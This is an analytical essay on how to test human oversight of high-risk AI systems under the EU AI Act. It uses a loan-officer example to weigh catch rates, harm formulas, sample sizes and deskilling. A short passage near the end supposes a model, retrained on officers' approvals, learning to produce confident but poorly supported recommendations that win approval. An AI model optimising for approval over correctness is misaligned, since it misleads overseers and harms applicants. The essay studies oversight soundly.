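An auditor who has to pass or fail a bank needs a threshold, preferably one chosen before anyone sees the results. An expert doesn't need one to tell a court that a loan officer probably didn't check a file. The AI Act doesn't provide a threshold. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, attributes the difficulty of setting one partly to the lack of any ground truth for "safe enough". Somebody therefore has to choose what to compare the overseer with, and that choice can determine whether the overseer passes.

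### Four possible benchmarks

Employee A reviewed 200 loan recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and caught 12 of the errors. A made 26 wrong decisions in total. A would have made 49 without the system, and the system alone would have made 20.

| Benchmark | Needed to pass | A's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed catch rate of, say, 80% | 16 of 20 errors caught | 12 | Fail |
| No worse than the unaided person | At most 49 wrong decisions | 26 | Pass |
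| No worse than the system alone | At most 20 wrong decisions | 26 | Fail |
| Better than both | Fewer than 20 wrong decisions | 26 | Fail |

A fixed catch rate is the easiest benchmark to explain and to write into a contract. But it doesn't count false overrides, and it means little unless the errors are equally hard to catch in every test. Almost anyone could catch 80% of the errors if they were all as obvious as an applicant's age listed as 400.

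A passes the comparison with unaided work mainly because the system is good. On the 20 files where the system was wrong, A would have got 16 right alone but got only 12 right after seeing its advice, so A fails the same benchmark there. A bank needs the comparison on all files to see whether the software has improved its decisions overall, and the comparison on those 20 to see how much wrong advice misleads its officers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A hospital could see a figure like that even if AI assistance reduced its doctors' total errors.

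### What the aim of reducing risk supports

Under Article 14(2), oversight should aim to prevent or minimise the risks that may emerge when the system is used. This supports comparing overseen use of the system with the system running alone, as long as the auditor counts harm and not just wrong decisions. An overseer who catches many errors but adds more harm than they remove is not reducing risk.

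Suppose a share p of the system's recommendations is wrong, and a missed error does w times as much harm as a false override. An officer with catch rate H and false override rate F reduces harm if

p × H × w > (1 − p) × F

The left side is the harm the officer prevents, and the right side is the harm the officer adds. For A, p is 0.1, H is 0.6 and F is 0.1, so A passes if w is above 1.5. If the software improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong and A's two rates stayed the same, A would pass only if w were above 16.5. An officer can therefore go from passing to failing without doing anything differently, and no single catch rate works as the pass mark for every system.

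A regulator could instead prescribe the calculation and make the provider state p and justify w before the test. A provider who could choose w afterwards could pass almost any officer who catches something.

The word "minimise" suggests that doing no worse is not enough if a practical change would prevent more harm. The Act doesn't explicitly require the officer and the system to outperform the officer alone, but a bank whose decisions harmed more applicants after it bought the software would find it hard to argue that it had minimised the risks of using it. Comparing the results with the officer's unaided work is a sensible second check. No court has yet ruled on which comparison Article 14 requires.

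### Whether people and AI outperform the better of the two

Requiring an overseer and a system together to outperform both the overseer alone and the system alone would fail many of the arrangements that researchers have tested. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose between set options, as loan officers do, the shortfall was 0.27.

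When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments with the same design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

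Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculation. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, but a second agent rechecked the data from 30 of the papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

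These averages cover very different tasks and measure performance, not harm to applicants, so they can't show whether a particular bank would pass. They do suggest what to expect where the software is better than the staff, as it is for A. More vigilance may not be the best remedy. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers consider this only a lead for future experiments. At the bank, the officer might verify the documents and ask about changes in the applicant's circumstances, and let the system weigh income against debts unless something doesn't match.

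### Where the number could come from

Breast cancer screening is a precedent, because radiologists also look for rare cases in a long queue. According to *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, all 11 guidelines on breast screening use the recall rate, which is the share of mammograms that lead to further checks. Ten also use the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women. Observational studies support upper limits on the recall rate, beyond which additional recalls do more harm than good. Most of the targets have two levels, acceptable and desirable, which would suit a regulator that wants to fail the worst arrangements without implying that the rest are good.

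Such targets often have little evidence behind them. Of the 20 measures in the breast screening guidelines, only five had support beyond expert opinion in any guideline. Expert opinion can also produce a standard that much of the profession doesn't meet. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) describes a consensus that radiologists should detect more than 2.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and recall between 5% and 12% of women. In a sample of American radiologists, 28% missed the detection target and 49% were outside the recall range.

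Burnside and colleagues based their thresholds on how American radiologists perform, setting the one for detection so that only the lowest tenth would fall below it. A bank could do the same with its officers. But a threshold based on colleagues can't reveal a weakness they all share. If nearly every officer accepts wrong scores for the self-employed, an officer who does so will look normal.

### How many errors a test needs

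An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The overseer's true catch rate could be below 50%, or just high enough to meet a pass mark of 80%.

A test that allows no misses needs fewer cases. Someone with a true catch rate of 80% would catch 14 errors in a row only about 4% of the time, so catching all 14 shows a rate above 80% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate above 90% takes 29 in a row. Without planted errors, the auditor has to wait for the system to make real ones. If the system is wrong in 1% of files, an officer would have to review about 1,400 files to encounter 14 errors and 2,900 to encounter 29, which would take roughly seven and fifteen weeks at 40 files a day. Experts would also have to recheck all those files to find the errors.

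A test that allows no misses would fail many good officers. An officer whose true catch rate is 90% would pass the 14-error test only 23% of the time. The bank would need about 85 planted errors to give that officer an 80% chance of passing while still failing 95% of officers whose true rate is 80%.

Small trials have the same weakness. The FDA's usual minimum is 15 people for each group of users. If all 15 catch the one planted error they each face, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%.

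False override rates are much easier to measure, because nearly every file is an opportunity for one. Burnside and colleagues calculated that a radiologist with a typical recall rate needs only 120 mammograms to show that the rate is acceptable, while a radiologist with a typical detection rate needs 2,770. At the bank, experts could recheck only the files that officers overrode, since these include every false override.

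### Testing officers or the whole arrangement

Estimating one officer's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 planted errors if the true rate is near 60%. Doing this for each of 400 officers would take about 37,000. To estimate the average for all 400 with the same precision, the bank needs only about 90 in total, each sent to a different, randomly chosen officer.

Testing the whole arrangement can also include safeguards that an individual test leaves out. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody looks at many cases over days or weeks and can have the system changed. If the first officer wrongly confirms a refusal, a second reviewer or the team that checks monthly results may still stop it. An arrangement can also fail even when each overseer might pass an individual test. When Gaube and colleagues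 applied their framework to hiring, writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

A group average can hide bad overseers. A group catch rate of 80% could mean that every officer catches four errors in five, or that 320 officers catch everything and 80 catch nothing. Article 26(2) requires the bank to appoint competent people, so it can't ignore that difference.

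Burnside and colleagues offer a fair way to handle individual scores: performance is adequate if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the threshold, inadequate if all of it is on the wrong side, and uncertain otherwise. Two of the four experienced radiologists they describe would have failed a simple annual pass mark in a bad year, when their detection rate fell below the threshold, but all four were adequate once the researchers combined three years of results. By the same rule, A's 12 out of 20 is uncertain against a mark of 80%, because the interval just includes 80%.

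The paper suggests that radiologists whose results raise doubts could then take a test with far more cancers than usual. A bank could likewise send officers whose results raise doubts to a session with many planted errors. Because people tend to do their best in tests, failing would be informative, but passing would show less about their ordinary work.

### What people do to pass

Suppose the bank tells A that officers need a catch rate of 80% to keep their oversight role. A can reach that rate by overriding more often, without getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. At the sensitivity of 1.53 calculated from A's earlier decisions, raising the catch rate to 80% would raise the false override rate from 10% to about 24%. A would pass, missing only four errors but adding about 44 new ones. A's total would rise from 26 wrong decisions to 48, almost as many as A would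 make without the system.

This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises the same problem for schemes that monitor overseers, and adds that employers may reuse the data to judge staff performance. The paper proposes that overseers who miss a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. Officers have less reason to be overcautious if a miss leads to a break than if it costs them a bonus.

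Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may similarly encourage providers to design systems that push overseers to overcorrect. The software company could put an orange "Check carefully" banner on every file, which would probably raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. The company would have a better test result to show, but the extra mistakes would cost the bank money and harm applicants, whose rights can suffer as much from an officer wrongly overriding an approval as from the system wrongly refusing them.

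The most direct remedy is to score both kinds of error and set a limit on each, as screening guidelines do, or to combine them in a single estimate of harm. Under the formula above, the newly suspicious A would fail unless a missed error did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false override, which is a stricter condition than A had to meet before. Some problems still won't show up in the scores. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. An auditor could read 30 overrides and check whether the stated reasons refer to anything in the files.

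Training to the test is harder to prevent, because trainers will concentrate on the errors they expect the bank to plant. The tester should keep at least one type of error out of all training material and report the results for that type separately. If officers catch a much larger share of the familiar errors than of the unfamiliar ones, that would show they had mainly learned the test.

### How long a pass lasts

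A pass applies to one version of the software, one group of staff and one set of working conditions. An update can cause the system to make errors on types of applicants for which officers have learned to trust it. If a fifth of the 400 officers leave and are replaced each year, 80 of the officers working a year after the original test will not have taken it. Continuous sampling picks up both changes without anyone having to decide when to retest, provided the bank analyses the results from before and after each update separately.

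The overseers who stay may become less skilled. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve an AI agent's work all day get less practice at doing the work themselves and then find it harder to see what is wrong with it. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts. The strongest measurements of skill loss come from medicine, and they conflict.

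*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

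Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. But the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

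Skill loss could affect a bank's benchmark as well as its officers' scores. If officers get worse at assessing loans by themselves, "no worse than the unaided person" becomes an easier standard to meet every year. The bank should therefore record their unaided performance before it introduces the system and keep that figure as the baseline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and a bank could score those sessions to check whether skills are slipping.

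They also suggest warning signs that could prompt a bank to retest early. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or officers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A bank also has reason to retest if the software company has retrained its model on officers' decisions. If tired officers approve confident but poorly supported recommendations, and the company treats approval as success, the model may learn to make more such recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a potential risk of AI agents.

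### Who has to prove that oversight works

Green (2021), the review of 41 oversight policies that Crick cites, objects that human oversight lets vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that evidence supports the form of human oversight it plans. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

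The AI Act requires only part of what Green proposes. The provider has to assess its oversight measures, but for credit scoring nobody outside the company has to approve the assessment before the system goes on sale. Green wrote about government, and a public vote on every bank's software would be impractical. The burden of proof is easier to apply to banks. If a bank or provider relies on loan officers to make an imperfect system acceptable, it should have evidence that they catch its errors. Otherwise, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the officers miss errors, without access to the logs or the software.

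Cost is the main objection. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without an AI compliance department will be unsure what the law requires and may put off using AI. They also want to avoid unduly burdening providers and deployers with testing. But much of the expense is in preparing realistic files with known answers, and the software company could do that once for all its customers. A lender with eight officers could then plant one error per officer each week and have 96 results after twelve weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points.

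*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. A bank buying a scoring system now could ask for the provider's test results and a library of test files, and require new results after each major update. Small lenders have less bargaining power, so regulators or trade associations have reason to publish model contract terms.

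### A proposal for testing in stages

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing a potential "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system. The scheme proposed below combines these ideas with Burnside and colleagues' three categories. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative.

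| Stage | Evidence | Systems it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs | Training records, instructions for use, the provider's test results and review times | All high-risk systems |
| Sample test | About 100 planted errors spread across the overseers, plus a check of false overrides | Systems that could do severe harm, and those with missing records, implausibly short reviews or a major update |
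| Controlled trial | A randomised comparison of screen designs, workloads or training | Systems that fail the sample test or twice get an uncertain result |

Suppose the estimated harm from a particular system means its overseers must catch 80% of errors. With 100 planted errors, they would pass by catching 89 or more and fail by catching 71 or fewer. A result in between would be inconclusive and require a second sample. The bank would also need the overseers' false override rate to be below the limit set for that system.

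Who pays should depend on the stage. The bank keeps most of the documents and logs, and can run the sample test with the provider's files. The provider should normally pay for the trial because it can change the screen for every customer. The exception is when the sample test shows that officers fail only when the bank gives them too little time.

If the authority starts with documents, a bank with excellent paperwork and inattentive officers might never reach the sample test. The authority could also choose some systems for that test at random each year, regardless of how good their files look.
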